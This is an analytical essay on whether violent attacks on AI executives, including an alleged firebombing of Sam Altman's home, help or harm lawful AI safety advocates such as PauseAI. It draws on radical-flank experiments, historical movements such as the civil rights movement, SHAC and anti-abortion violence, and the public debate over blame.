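The identification explanation is also less certain than the overall result. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions but only measured identification, so some participants may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. Testori (2026) also points out in *Do Words Matter* that the experiment measured people's intentions, not their willingness to make real sacrifices. Someone who says they would attend a rally may not give up a Saturday to do so.

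### Later experiments disagree

Dasch and colleagues ran their two experiments in 2021, before the 2022 paper appeared, so they weren't trying to replicate it. Their participants read invented newspaper articles about two groups, in which both were peaceful, both were violent, or one was peaceful and the other violent.

In the British experiment, which had 485 participants, the groups protested against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. The violent group harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 on a 7-point scale when the other group was violent, compared with 3.36 when both were peaceful. The effect size was 0.50, more than three times that in the 2022 experiments.

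The American experiment, with 455 participants, produced a different result. The groups wanted to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, in Uintah County. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment. Support for the peaceful group was only slightly higher when it was paired with the violent group (3.83) than with another peaceful one (3.56), an effect size of 0.16 that could easily be due to chance. Support for the violent group differed more clearly, and was lower when it was paired with a peaceful group (1.91) than with another violent one (2.70).

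People who already cared about the environment did support the peaceful anti-fracking group more when the other group was violent. Dasch and colleagues suspect their sample was too small to detect a general gain. That is plausible, because 0.16 is close to the effect in the 2022 experiments, which had far more participants. But the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic people wasn't statistically significant either, so it is too early to conclude that only sympathisers respond.

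The British result also fits the contrast explanation less well than it first appears. Participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent (2.32) than when both were peaceful (2.08). If contrast worked by making moderates' tactics look milder, the rating should have fallen. Participants still identified more with the peaceful group when the other group was violent, perhaps because they wanted to take its side.

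Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, then gave the university articles to 127 Americans and found no clear gain in support, with an effect of 0.03. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 0.35 either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with the original 0.50 but compatible with 0.14. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 would take about 1,600 people. The original sample was British, and Kane notes that it was also more female and more conservative.

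The strongest evidence against a positive effect comes from *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which describes a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Each participant either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or was in a control group. The extreme protests didn't increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided participants about equally, each condition had around 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 almost every time. Small samples therefore can't explain this result, though they might explain Kane's.

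| Test | Participants | Most extreme tactics | Effect on support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Blockades, blood on trucks, advocating violence | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Property damage, stones thrown at cars | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, university food | 485 | Harassment, an injured guard | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | Riot, destroyed equipment | 0.16, not significant |
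| Kane, university food | 127 | Harassment, an injured guard | 0.03, not significant |
| French climate experiment | 8,001 | Damage to infrastructure | No evidence of a gain |

On this evidence, radicals probably increase support for moderates very slightly on average, though they may have no effect in some countries. None of the six tests found that radicals significantly reduced support for a separate moderate group. However, a peaceful group may do unusually well in an experiment that describes it clearly to participants.

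### The Just Stop Oil survey

Studies of real protests are more natural but less controlled. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that protest works.

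The rise may have had other causes. The United Nations held its annual climate summit the same month, and news about it could have increased support for environmental groups on its own. The researchers found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which strengthens the case for a flank effect. But people who started following climate news that month would probably have heard more about both groups.

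Even if the protests caused the whole rise, that would show only the effect of nonviolent protest. A Waging Nonviolence article (2022) on the same campaign reports no loss of support for the climate policies Just Stop Oil backed, but adds that researchers have found such losses more often when tactics verge on violence.

### Harm to the activists and the cause

A moderate group can gain supporters while its cause loses them, so experiments need to measure support for each separately. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, lowered support for the movement that used them. In five of the six, negative reactions to the protests also reduced support for the movement's main aim. The French experiment likewise found less support for climate policies such as a carbon tax,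 and support fell further when the protest was more severe.

Nylund and colleagues ran one experiment with 178 Australian psychology students and another with 511 people in the United Kingdom, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. In both experiments, the blockade reduced support for the activists responsible. In the British one, it also increased concern about climate change and the intention to act on it.

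Nylund suggests that climate change is so well known that people can dislike protesters without giving up on the issue. If so, AI safety advocates can't count on the same protection, because catastrophe from advanced AI is a newer and more disputed idea. People without a settled opinion of it may judge it partly by who believes in it.

The experiments also varied whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company or ordinary shoppers, and this made no difference. Participants may have thought the company's employees were ordinary people too. Some people might judge an attack on a billionaire executive less harshly, but these experiments can't show that, since nobody in them was attacked.

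### Violence in the wider research

Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) systematically reviewed the research on radical flank effects in *Rebels With a Cause*. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates and rarely have no effect. Many studies found a benefit, but Chamberlain and Madsen conclude that when radicals use violence, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely".

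According to the university's summary, radicals can help moderates without being popular, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and believe they haven't crossed a moral boundary, for example by attacking someone. After such an attack, people often turn against the moderates too.

This conclusion seems to conflict with the experiments, in which moderates sometimes gained support and never clearly lost it, even when the radical groups were violent. One explanation is that the experiments carefully described the peaceful group, while people who hear about real violence rarely get such a description. Dasch and colleagues cite a study which found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. People learned about the riot from the news or on the street, and some probably never considered which part of the movement was involved.

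"No change" may also be more common than it appears in published studies, because researchers and journals may be less interested in publishing studies that find no effect.

### How well the research fits violence over AI

None of the experiments closely resembles the attack on Altman's home. They describe organised groups, and mostly disruption or damage to property. The differences don't all push in the same direction:

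| Feature of the attack on Altman's home | Likely effect on support for safety advocates | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged attempt to kill | More harm, though contrast could grow too | Some evidence for harm; the rest is conjecture |
| Suspect had no role in any organisation | Weaker effect in either direction | Conjecture |
| Suspect had posted in PauseAI's chat server | More harm | Predicted by researchers but untested |
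| Few people know the advocates | More harm, or no effect | Conjecture |
| Suspect and advocates fear the same catastrophe | More harm | Conjecture |

Severity is the hardest of these to judge. Almost any lawful group looks mild beside someone accused of trying to kill a man in his home, so the contrast could be greater than in any of the experiments. But moderates may have little room to gain from it, because people in the climate experiment already rated the moderates' tactics only 19 out of 100 for radicalness when the other group was peaceful. Attempted murder also crosses the moral boundary that Chamberlain and Madsen associate with harm to moderates in their review. Their conclusion is cautious and covers many kinds of violence, so it suggests that harm is more likely but doesn't show how large it would be.

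The suspect had no role in any organisation, which should weaken both contrast and assimilation, since both depend on people linking him with the advocates. People who see him as a disturbed individual have no reason to change their opinion of PauseAI, and his lawyers' account of acute psychosis may encourage people to see him that way. The Indianapolis shooting could affect PauseAI only if violence in one strand affects another. Simpson and colleagues raise the possibility that radicals also affect neighboring movements, but their experiments didn't test it.

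The suspect's messages in PauseAI's chat server make it easier to connect him with the group. Simpson and colleagues expect that if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are closely aligned, moderates will gain less support and could even lose some. The American experiment by Dasch and colleagues is weak evidence for this. Its article mentioned that the two anti-fracking groups had once been one, and the moderates gained less support than in the British experiment, whose article mentioned no shared past. But the experiments also differed in country, issue and type of violence. Moderates can try to break the connection by distancing themselves from the radicals. In an Austrian experiment, *They're going too far*, moderates gained support only if they did this.

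Participants in the experiments also knew far more about the moderates than most people know about safety advocates. They had just read a description of a peaceful group, and about half of those in the British survey already supported Friends of the Earth. Many Americans have probably never heard of PauseAI, so contrast with radicals can't improve their opinion of it. If they first hear of PauseAI in an article about a firebombing, they may mainly associate it with the crime.

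The timing could still help PauseAI in that case. An article that describes the attack and then explains that PauseAI forbids violence would present the two one right after the other, much as the experiments did. The greater risk to PauseAI may come months later, when a reader who remembers only that the suspect had some link to an AI safety group meets one of that group's volunteers.

In the experiments, radicals and moderates shared a cause, but nobody told participants that the moderates' arguments had inspired the violence. AI safety advocates and violent radicals share a fear of extinction, and Weiss-Blatt and other critics accuse the advocates of inspiring violence with their arguments. People who accept this accusation have a reason to blame PauseAI even if they know it is peaceful, so seeming mild by comparison might not protect it.

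An experiment about AI could separate some of these effects. One set of participants would read an unrelated news story, another would read about an attack by a man with no ties to a lawful safety group, and a third would read about the same attack by a man who had posted in the group's chat server. Everyone would then read the same description of the group, half of each set immediately and the rest a week later, to test whether contrast gives way to assimilation. Reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.14 would take about 800 people in each of the six conditions, or 4,800 in all.

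## What past movements show about violence and policy

A group can gain supporters without changing any law, and a law can change while public opinion stays the same. Violence may therefore affect policy in ways that the experiments on support for moderates can't detect. It could do so by at least five routes:

- **Attention:** An attack puts a cause on the front page, though journalists may write about the crime instead of the grievance.
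- **Cheap concessions:** Officials or companies give moderates part of what they want, because it costs less than a continuing fight with radicals.
- **Votes:** Frightened people change their vote, or angry people vote for the first time.
- **Fear:** Targets resign, close down or stop doing what the attackers object to.
- **Repression:** Officials pass harsher laws or investigate the whole movement.

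Several of these can happen at once. A bombing at a laboratory might lead one scientist to quit and a legislature to protect the others. The bomber might count the resignation as a success, but a lawful group that wanted better regulation would have gained nothing.

### Gupta's model of concessions

In a 2002 paper on nationalist movements, the political scientist Devashree Gupta modeled concessions and repression as the outcomes of a game. The moderates move first and choose whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals. An outside actor, usually a government, sees that choice and decides whether to make concessions. If the government refuses, the result depends on how strong it is.

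| Moderates' choice | Government concedes | Strong government refuses | Weak government refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish themselves from radicals | Moderates gain and radicals lose | Whole movement loses | Radicals gain and moderates lose |
| Don't distinguish themselves | Whole movement gains | Whole movement loses | Whole movement gains |

Only the first result is a positive radical flank effect in Gupta's sense, because the moderates win at the radicals' expense. The effect requires moderates who have separated themselves from the radicals and a government willing to deal with those moderates.

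The moderates have to decide whether to denounce the radicals before they know how the government will respond, and they may misjudge its strength. Suppose they think they have a 30% chance of concessions if they denounce the radicals and a 10% chance if they don't. Against a strong government, denouncing the radicals triples their chance of winning anything, because they lose if it refuses concessions, whether or not they denounced the radicals. Against a weak government, they would do better to keep quiet, because the movement then gains whether or not the government makes concessions. This helps explain why a movement that expects a government to fall may tolerate violence that a movement lobbying a stable government would condemn.

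The model leaves out both the public and the moral reasons for condemning violence. It also assumes that moderates can distinguish themselves from radicals just by choosing to, but their opponents may keep treating the two as one group.

Companies can make concessions too. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, ran an online experiment in which participants played the roles of two internet companies and two activist groups that wanted better privacy. One group threatened the companies with a hacking campaign. The other offered to work with one company and protect it from that campaign, so the companies had to compete for its help. The more damage the first group threatened, the more the companies offered the second group.

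The deal made sense because the cooperative group could provide protection. But PauseAI can't promise Sam Altman that a stranger won't attack his home, so making concessions to PauseAI after an attack wouldn't make a company safer. The company might even worry that a concession would encourage the next attacker.

### Money and votes in the civil rights era

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" while studying who paid for the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that Black militants had provoked a white backlash against moderates. Haines reasoned that a backlash would have reduced outside donations to moderate groups, so he collected income figures for seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. They ranged from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

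Outside income for the moderates generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups received less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. However, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) points out that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. The gaps weaken the claim about moderates less than this figure suggests, because the records of groups such as the NAACP were fairly complete.

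A bigger problem is that during the same years, Americans saw on television how police attacked peaceful marchers, which could have moved donors to give more even without the militants. Morgan also notes that Haines credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable but left both groups out of his income data.

Haines made a similar argument about legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both met longstanding demands of moderate groups. But most of the large riots came later. The Watts riot in Los Angeles, for example, began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. If a crisis pushed Congress to act, it consisted mainly of nonviolent protest and violence against the protesters.

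Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that the Democratic presidential vote rose by about 1.6% to 2.5% in nearby counties after nonviolent Black-led protests. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow estimates that in 1968 they moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans, perhaps enough to elect Richard Nixon.

Riots don't happen at random, so simply comparing places with and without them could mislead. Wasow instead compared counties that were rainy or dry after Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities but rain kept people indoors in some places. If that rain affected the November vote only by preventing riots, the comparison shows how the riots affected the vote. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because rain falls on whole regions at once, and a dry region might have been turning toward Nixon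 for other reasons.

Peaceful and violent protests both attracted attention, but to different subjects. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41% named a problem related to crime and disorder. Wasow's study of newspapers found the same contrast, with peaceful protests followed by coverage of rights and violent ones by coverage of riots. Activists got the most sympathetic coverage when they stayed peaceful and the police attacked them.

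Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found a more favorable response to the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which followed a jury's failure to convict the police officers who had beaten Rodney King. They compared votes on school spending before and after the riot, and report in The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire?* (2018) that support for the spending rose most in the parts of the city closest to the riot and didn't rise in the rest of California. Record numbers of people in Los Angeles, especially Black residents, registered to vote immediately after the riot, mostly as Democrats.

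The local pattern makes it unlikely that a statewide trend caused the change. The riot's effect is harder to separate from that of the verdict, which angered many of the same people. Some of them might have registered even if nobody had rioted.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because a riot can mobilise people who share the grievance while alarming people who live far away. Wasow studied white voters across the country choosing a president, and Enos and colleagues studied a city's residents voting on schools. Enos also told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s are hard to compare with the present, because racial tension was then near its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive.

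### Comparisons of many movements

A single movement can't show what usually happens. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) compares 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. It counts a campaign as successful only if the campaign achieved all of its stated aims.

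| Armed group active at the same time | Campaigns | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
| One that arose within the movement | 29 | 41% |
| One outside the movement | 19 | 53% |

The 14-point gap between the first two rows isn't statistically significant, and it stayed insignificant when Chenoweth and Schock accounted for factors such as democracy and population. But a sample of 106 is too small to show that armed groups have no effect, which is how people often summarise this result. A rough 95% interval runs from a success rate 33 points lower with an armed group to one 4 points higher, so the data are compatible with serious harm but hardly with a large benefit.

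Campaigns with an armed group had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. Bigger campaigns succeeded more often, so violence may make a campaign less likely to succeed by discouraging people from joining. A parent might join a peaceful march but stay home if gunmen are active in the same city.

Chenoweth and Schock also looked closely at four campaigns. They conclude that armed groups hurt the campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa in the 1950s, and had both good and bad effects on those in the Philippines in the 1980s and South Africa in the last decade of apartheid.

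The sociologist William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. People on both sides of the argument cite his study because it has two relevant findings. Groups that used force tended to be more successful than groups that didn't, but a less militant group was no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was working for the same interests. The second finding matters more for PauseAI, which isn't going to use force itself. Gamson's groups did most of their work before television, so few people would have seen pictures of the violence.

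### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Donations, votes for a school budget and the fall of a dictator are different outcomes, and one can improve while another gets worse. Chenoweth and Schock complain that researchers have often treated extra money or attention as a victory. A lawful AI group might receive more donations after an attack and still lose every vote in Congress.

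Researchers also mean different things by "radical". Haines included groups that mainly held sit-ins at segregated lunch counters. Chenoweth and Schock counted an armed wing within a movement only if it had killed at least one opponent. By that standard, the opposition to AI still had no violent flank after the attack on Altman's home, which injured nobody.

The most difficult problem is reverse causation: radicals may affect a movement's success, but its success or failure may also produce radicals. *Social Movement Theory Perspectives on Group Mobilisation, Radicalisation, and Violent Extremism* (Salman, Marsden and Lewis, 2025), a review of research on how movements turn violent, links radical flanks to a lack of progress, rapid growth and the state's response. If a lack of progress produces radicals, violence will look more harmful than it is, because it appears in movements that were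 already losing. If rapid growth produces them, violence will look more helpful than it is.

Invented numbers show how large this error can be. Imagine 50 campaigns against brutal governments, which succeed 30% of the time, and 50 against mild ones, which succeed 70% of the time. Suppose violence makes no difference to either. If brutality drives people to take up arms, armed groups might appear in 40 of the first set but only 10 of the second:

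- With armed groups: (40 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7) / 50 = 38% succeed
- Without armed groups: (10 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.7) / 50 = 62% succeed

The gap is 24 points even though violence had no effect. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that their finding about participation might have the same weakness, since low turnout could lead frustrated activists to take up arms.

An admirer of the gunman who shot at the Indianapolis councilman's home could make the same mistake about AI, by crediting the shooting for Governor Hochul's pause on large data centers in New York three months later. Birmingham, Alabama, had adopted its own pause in March, before the shooting, and opposition was growing across the country. That growing opposition could have led to both the New York pause and the shooting.

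### Attacks on particular people and companies

Riots and rebellions involve thousands of people. The attacks of April 2026 more closely resemble campaigns in which a few people singled out executives, doctors or scientists. Researchers can't compare these cases with identical movements that stayed peaceful, so much of the evidence comes from the order of events.

| Case | Targets | Lawful moderates | Law |
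|---|---|---|---|
| Huntingdon Life Sciences | Lost banks and insurers but survived | No clear loss of public support | New offenses and a terrorism label |
| Abortion providers | Some stopped work | Lost blockades as a tactic but later won in court | Federal protection for clinics |
| Earth Liberation Front | Costly damage, little change in plans | Official suspicion | Long sentences |
| UnitedHealthcare | More security and some concessions | More attention to their complaints | No major federal reform in the following year |

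In 1999 British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. Supporters picketed the company's banks, insurers and customers, and some sent threats or vandalised homes. In 2001 masked men beat its managing director, Brian Cass, with pickaxe handles. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its loan, the insurance broker Marsh dropped the company, and the British government had to arrange banking and insurance for it. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed listing Huntingdon's parent company on the morning that trading was due to begin.

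This is probably the clearest success for intimidation among the four cases. It worked because a bank could abandon Huntingdon and lose very little. But the company survived because drug makers still needed its tests and the government wouldn't let it collapse.

The legal response was severe. Britain created new offenses in 2005 to protect animal research companies and their suppliers. In March 2006, a US jury convicted six activists and SHAC's American organization under a 1992 law. Congress still passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act that November, partly to cover the banks and other businesses that SHAC had targeted.

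Some lawful activists feared that the act would also cover them. Five of them challenged it, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2014 because they had no reasonable fear of prosecution for peaceful protest. A law can still deter people who don't know how a court would read it, especially when its title contains the word "terrorism".

There is little sign that the public turned against animal welfare in general. The month Congress passed the act, about 62% of Arizona voters chose to ban small crates for pigs and calves. That vote was about farms, so it doesn't show what people thought of groups that opposed animal testing.

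**Abortion providers.** In March 1993 a gunman murdered David Gunn, a doctor who performed abortions in Florida. In May 1994 President Clinton signed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people from obtaining or providing reproductive health services. Even with the law in place, attacks on clinics killed four more people before the end of 1994.

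Anti-abortion violence had some of the effect the attackers wanted. *Aftershocks*, a paper by the economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer, found that attacks between 1973 and 2003 reduced abortion services in the areas attacked. The overall effect was much smaller because many women traveled elsewhere. After George Tiller was murdered in 2009, his clinic in Wichita closed, and the city had no abortion clinic for almost four years.

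The violence had consequences for lawful opponents of abortion. Chenoweth and Schock cite research by the sociologist Deana Rohlinger, who found that moderate anti-abortion groups could benefit from others' extreme rhetoric but had to distance themselves when the extremists used violence. The FACE Act also punished peaceful blockades, which thousands of activists had joined. Blockades had been declining since 1989, so the law wasn't the only reason they became rare.

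The violence didn't stop the anti-abortion movement from winning in the long run. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, after lawful groups had spent decades working to elect sympathetic politicians and get sympathetic judges appointed. In 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act, and his administration restricted the law's use. But the movement had the support of churches, millions of voters and one of the two major parties, and AI safety advocates have much less support to rely on if violence sets them back.

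**The Earth Liberation Front.** Between 1996 and 2001, a small group of activists set fires across the western United States, often in the name of the Earth Liberation Front. They caused more than $40 million in damage and killed nobody. In 1998 they burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado to stop it from expanding into lynx habitat. The resort rebuilt and expanded. In 2001 they set fire to a University of Washington building because of one scientist's research on poplar trees, and destroyed endangered plants that other botanists were growing there.

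Much of the harm to lawful environmentalists came from officials. Members of Congress wrote to large environmental groups in 2001 and asked them to denounce such attacks, and in 2005 an FBI official called animal rights and environmental extremists the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI for investigating people connected with Greenpeace and other advocacy groups on weak evidence, though he didn't find that agents had chosen the groups for their views. The arsonists received sentences of up to 13 years, and a judge treated some of the fires as terrorism.

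**UnitedHealthcare.** The killing of the insurer's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in December 2024 is the best recent comparison with the attack on Altman. Companies hired more guards and removed executives' details from their websites. The day after the killing, another insurer, Anthem, dropped a plan to limit how long it would pay for anesthesia during surgery. Doctors had been criticizing the plan for weeks and state officials had also objected, so fear may not explain the decision, despite the timing.

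The evidence that the killing influenced a later concession is better. In June 2025 dozens of insurers promised to require advance approval for fewer treatments. Mehmet Oz, the federal official in charge of Medicare, explained the pressure on them by saying, "There's violence in the streets over these issues." Doctors and patients had wanted this change for years, so the promise looks like a positive radical flank effect. But the promise was voluntary, and insurers had made a similar one in 2018 with disappointing results. Congress passed no general law against unfair denials in the year after the killing.

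Lawful critics of insurers had an advantage that AI safety advocates lack. Many Americans have had an insurer refuse to pay for something, so they could condemn the murder and still recognise the critics' complaint. Safety advocates are warning about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced.

### Just Stop Oil as a nonviolent comparison

A movement can face repression even if its members attack no one. Just Stop Oil demanded an end to new British oil and gas licenses, and its members blocked roads and interrupted sports events without hurting anyone. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) asked whether the group had damaged its own cause, looking separately at public opinion and policy, and at the group's demand and the wider movement. They defend the tactic, but two of the three had belonged to other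 climate groups that break the law in protest, which may have influenced their judgment.

Just Stop Oil drew a lot of attention. For much of the period from 2022 to 2025, British newspapers mentioned it more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample wasn't representative, but the result fits the press coverage. Only about 14% of articles about the group mentioned oil and gas licenses, the subject of that demand. Most articles sampled from April 2022 quoted an activist, but that share had roughly halved by June 2023.

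| Question | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did people turn against climate policy? | Concern about climate stayed high; support for a license ban fell in 2023 and recovered by 2025 | Probably not because of the protests |
| Did people turn against climate activism? | Only 16% liked Just Stop Oil | Unclear for other groups |
| Did policy get worse? | The Labour government kept its ban on new licenses | No sign of it |
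| Did repression increase? | Ministers cited the group to justify new protest laws | Probably somewhat |

Support for a license ban fell mainly among Conservative voters, while the Conservative government was arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Berglund and colleagues think the government's argument explains the fall better than the protests do, because most people didn't know what the protesters wanted. Labour might have adopted the ban on new licenses without Just Stop Oil, so the ban isn't proof that the protests succeeded.

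In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil members to between four and five years in prison, and police used the new protest laws mainly against the group. In 2023 only 29% of the public had favored prison for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road. But when a 2024 poll asked about Just Stop Oil's jailed members, most people approved of the sentences. People can accept punishments for an unpopular group that they would reject in general, and this could happen with Stop AI even if its members never hurt anyone.

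### Which conditions hold for AI

Past movements suggest several conditions that make a benefit to moderates more likely. Only some of them hold for safety advocates in the United States:

| Condition that favors moderates | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| The public already wants some change | Yes, though more people want a slowdown than a halt |
| The issue doesn't divide the parties sharply | Mostly, for now |
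| The radical flank is weak | Yes |
| Moderates are easy to distinguish from radicals | Only for people who know the groups |
| A concession would be cheap | Yes for testing, no for a halt |
| A concession would stop the attacks | No |
| Officials can't simply crush the movement | No |

The least familiar of these conditions is a weak radical flank. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical groups make the center of a movement look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. A handful of attackers with no organisation is about as weak as a flank can be. But the argument is about groups, and a lone attacker has no leaders for anyone to refuse to negotiate with.

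The effect of radical opposition also depends on how much discretion officials have. In a study of opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, Grandy and Hiatt found that radical opposition hurt the companies' prospects more when regulators had wide discretion, and that the effect reversed when regulators had little. Congress has wide discretion over advanced AI, while a planning board has to follow zoning rules. If the pattern carries over, radical pressure is more likely to help opponents in national AI policy than in a dispute over one data center. The study doesn't show how a regulator would respond to an attempted murder, though.

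In Gupta's model, safety advocates face a strong government, so they can gain only if it makes concessions. Concessions are most likely when they cost little. An attack might make officials more willing to require safety tests, which the Future of Life Institute and many think tanks would welcome. It is much less likely to bring about the international halt that PauseAI wants, which would cost AI companies far more. Any benefit would therefore go mostly to the most moderate advocates, while PauseAI would still bear much of the suspicion.

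Intimidation is also less likely to work on AI companies than on Huntingdon's bankers. The bankers could find other customers, but OpenAI's investors have staked billions of dollars on its success. An individual researcher might still resign out of fear, but the company could hire a replacement, perhaps one who cares less about safety.

Protecting targets is the easiest response for politicians, because they can agree to protect executives and data centers without agreeing about AI. The wording of such a law matters to safety advocates. A law against only attacks and threats would not hinder them, but one that also covered obstruction, as the FACE Act did, would apply to Stop AI's blockades.

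## How safety advocates are blamed and how they respond

People began arguing over who was to blame for the attack on Sam Altman's home before the federal charges were public. That weekend Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers", a mocking name for people who warn of extinction, should look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, also linked the attack to the doomers and said that such ideas "do have consequences".

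Some accusers only wanted advocates to choose their words more carefully, while others wanted them to stop warning of extinction or to answer for the crime in court. Evidence for the first demand isn't evidence for the other two.

### The case against the advocates

In Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, Jordan Schachtel accuses safety advocates of creating an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". He argues that many of them judge acts by their results, so the greater the harm they expect, the more extreme the response they can justify. They may prefer petitions, but he asks what they will do if petitions fail and the companies keep building AI. Until their leaders answer, he writes, their condemnations of violence "will ring hollow".

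A remark by the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, somewhat supports this argument. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, he told a podcast that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" before considering violence. Someone with that view rejects violence only for now, and may soon decide that peaceful means have run out if they also expect everyone to die within a few years.

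Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, objected more to the advocates' language. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) quotes him as calling the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" "out of control". He complained that people in that crowd call their opponents murderers and traitors, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026). Calling someone a murderer predicts a catastrophe and also blames a person for it, and an attacker may feel entitled to stop that person.

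Ball also compared the advocates' condemnations of violence to the phrase "this is not financial advice", which people say to protect themselves before recommending a stock they still hope you will buy.

The investor Marc Andreessen went furthest, saying, according to The AI Daily Brief, that people who preach an apocalypse cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. The legal claim is wrong under current American law. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected even speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A book that predicts extinction falls far short of meeting those conditions.

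The accusers also exaggerated some facts. Schachtel counted the gunshot near Altman's home two days later as a second attack by the movement's followers, but OpenAI said that incident had nothing to do with Altman. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI member". PauseAI says he had only joined its public chat server.

### Whether warnings of extinction cause violence

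Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, gives the most careful account of how warnings might lead to violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, she argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State and Ted Kaczynski.

Her examples show that apocalyptic belief can accompany violence, but not how often. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, or about 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them attack anyone, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence, though it could still push a few unstable people toward it.

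Moreno-Gama may be one of them. The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt read his online posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. The warnings plausibly shaped at least his choice of target. It is much harder to know whether he would have stayed peaceful without them, especially if he was psychotic at the time, as his lawyers say.

Wright separates two questions that people in the dispute often confuse. He thinks people are not morally responsible for a crime their words provoked if they neither supported it nor meant to encourage it. But he thinks it is fair to ask whether certain kinds of speech make such crimes more likely, because conscientious people can then adjust what they say.

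### A crime doesn't refute a warning

The advocates' simplest reply is that the firebomb attack in San Francisco has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone, because that depends on how AI systems behave. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to reject a belief because somebody might use it to argue for violence.

This is a good answer to people who want the warnings to stop, but not to Ball, who could accept that a warning is true and still object to the word "murderer". A newspaper that discovers a factory is poisoning a river should print the story even if an angry reader might attack the manager, but it doesn't need to print the manager's home address.

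The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, tries to draw that line for AI. He shares the fear of extinction and thinks most prominent advocates have behaved well, but he wants the rest to drop several expressions:

- calling developers "murderers" or "evil"
- saying that AI companies brought an attack on themselves
- asking "what did you expect?"
- calling violence the inevitable result of failing to stop the companies

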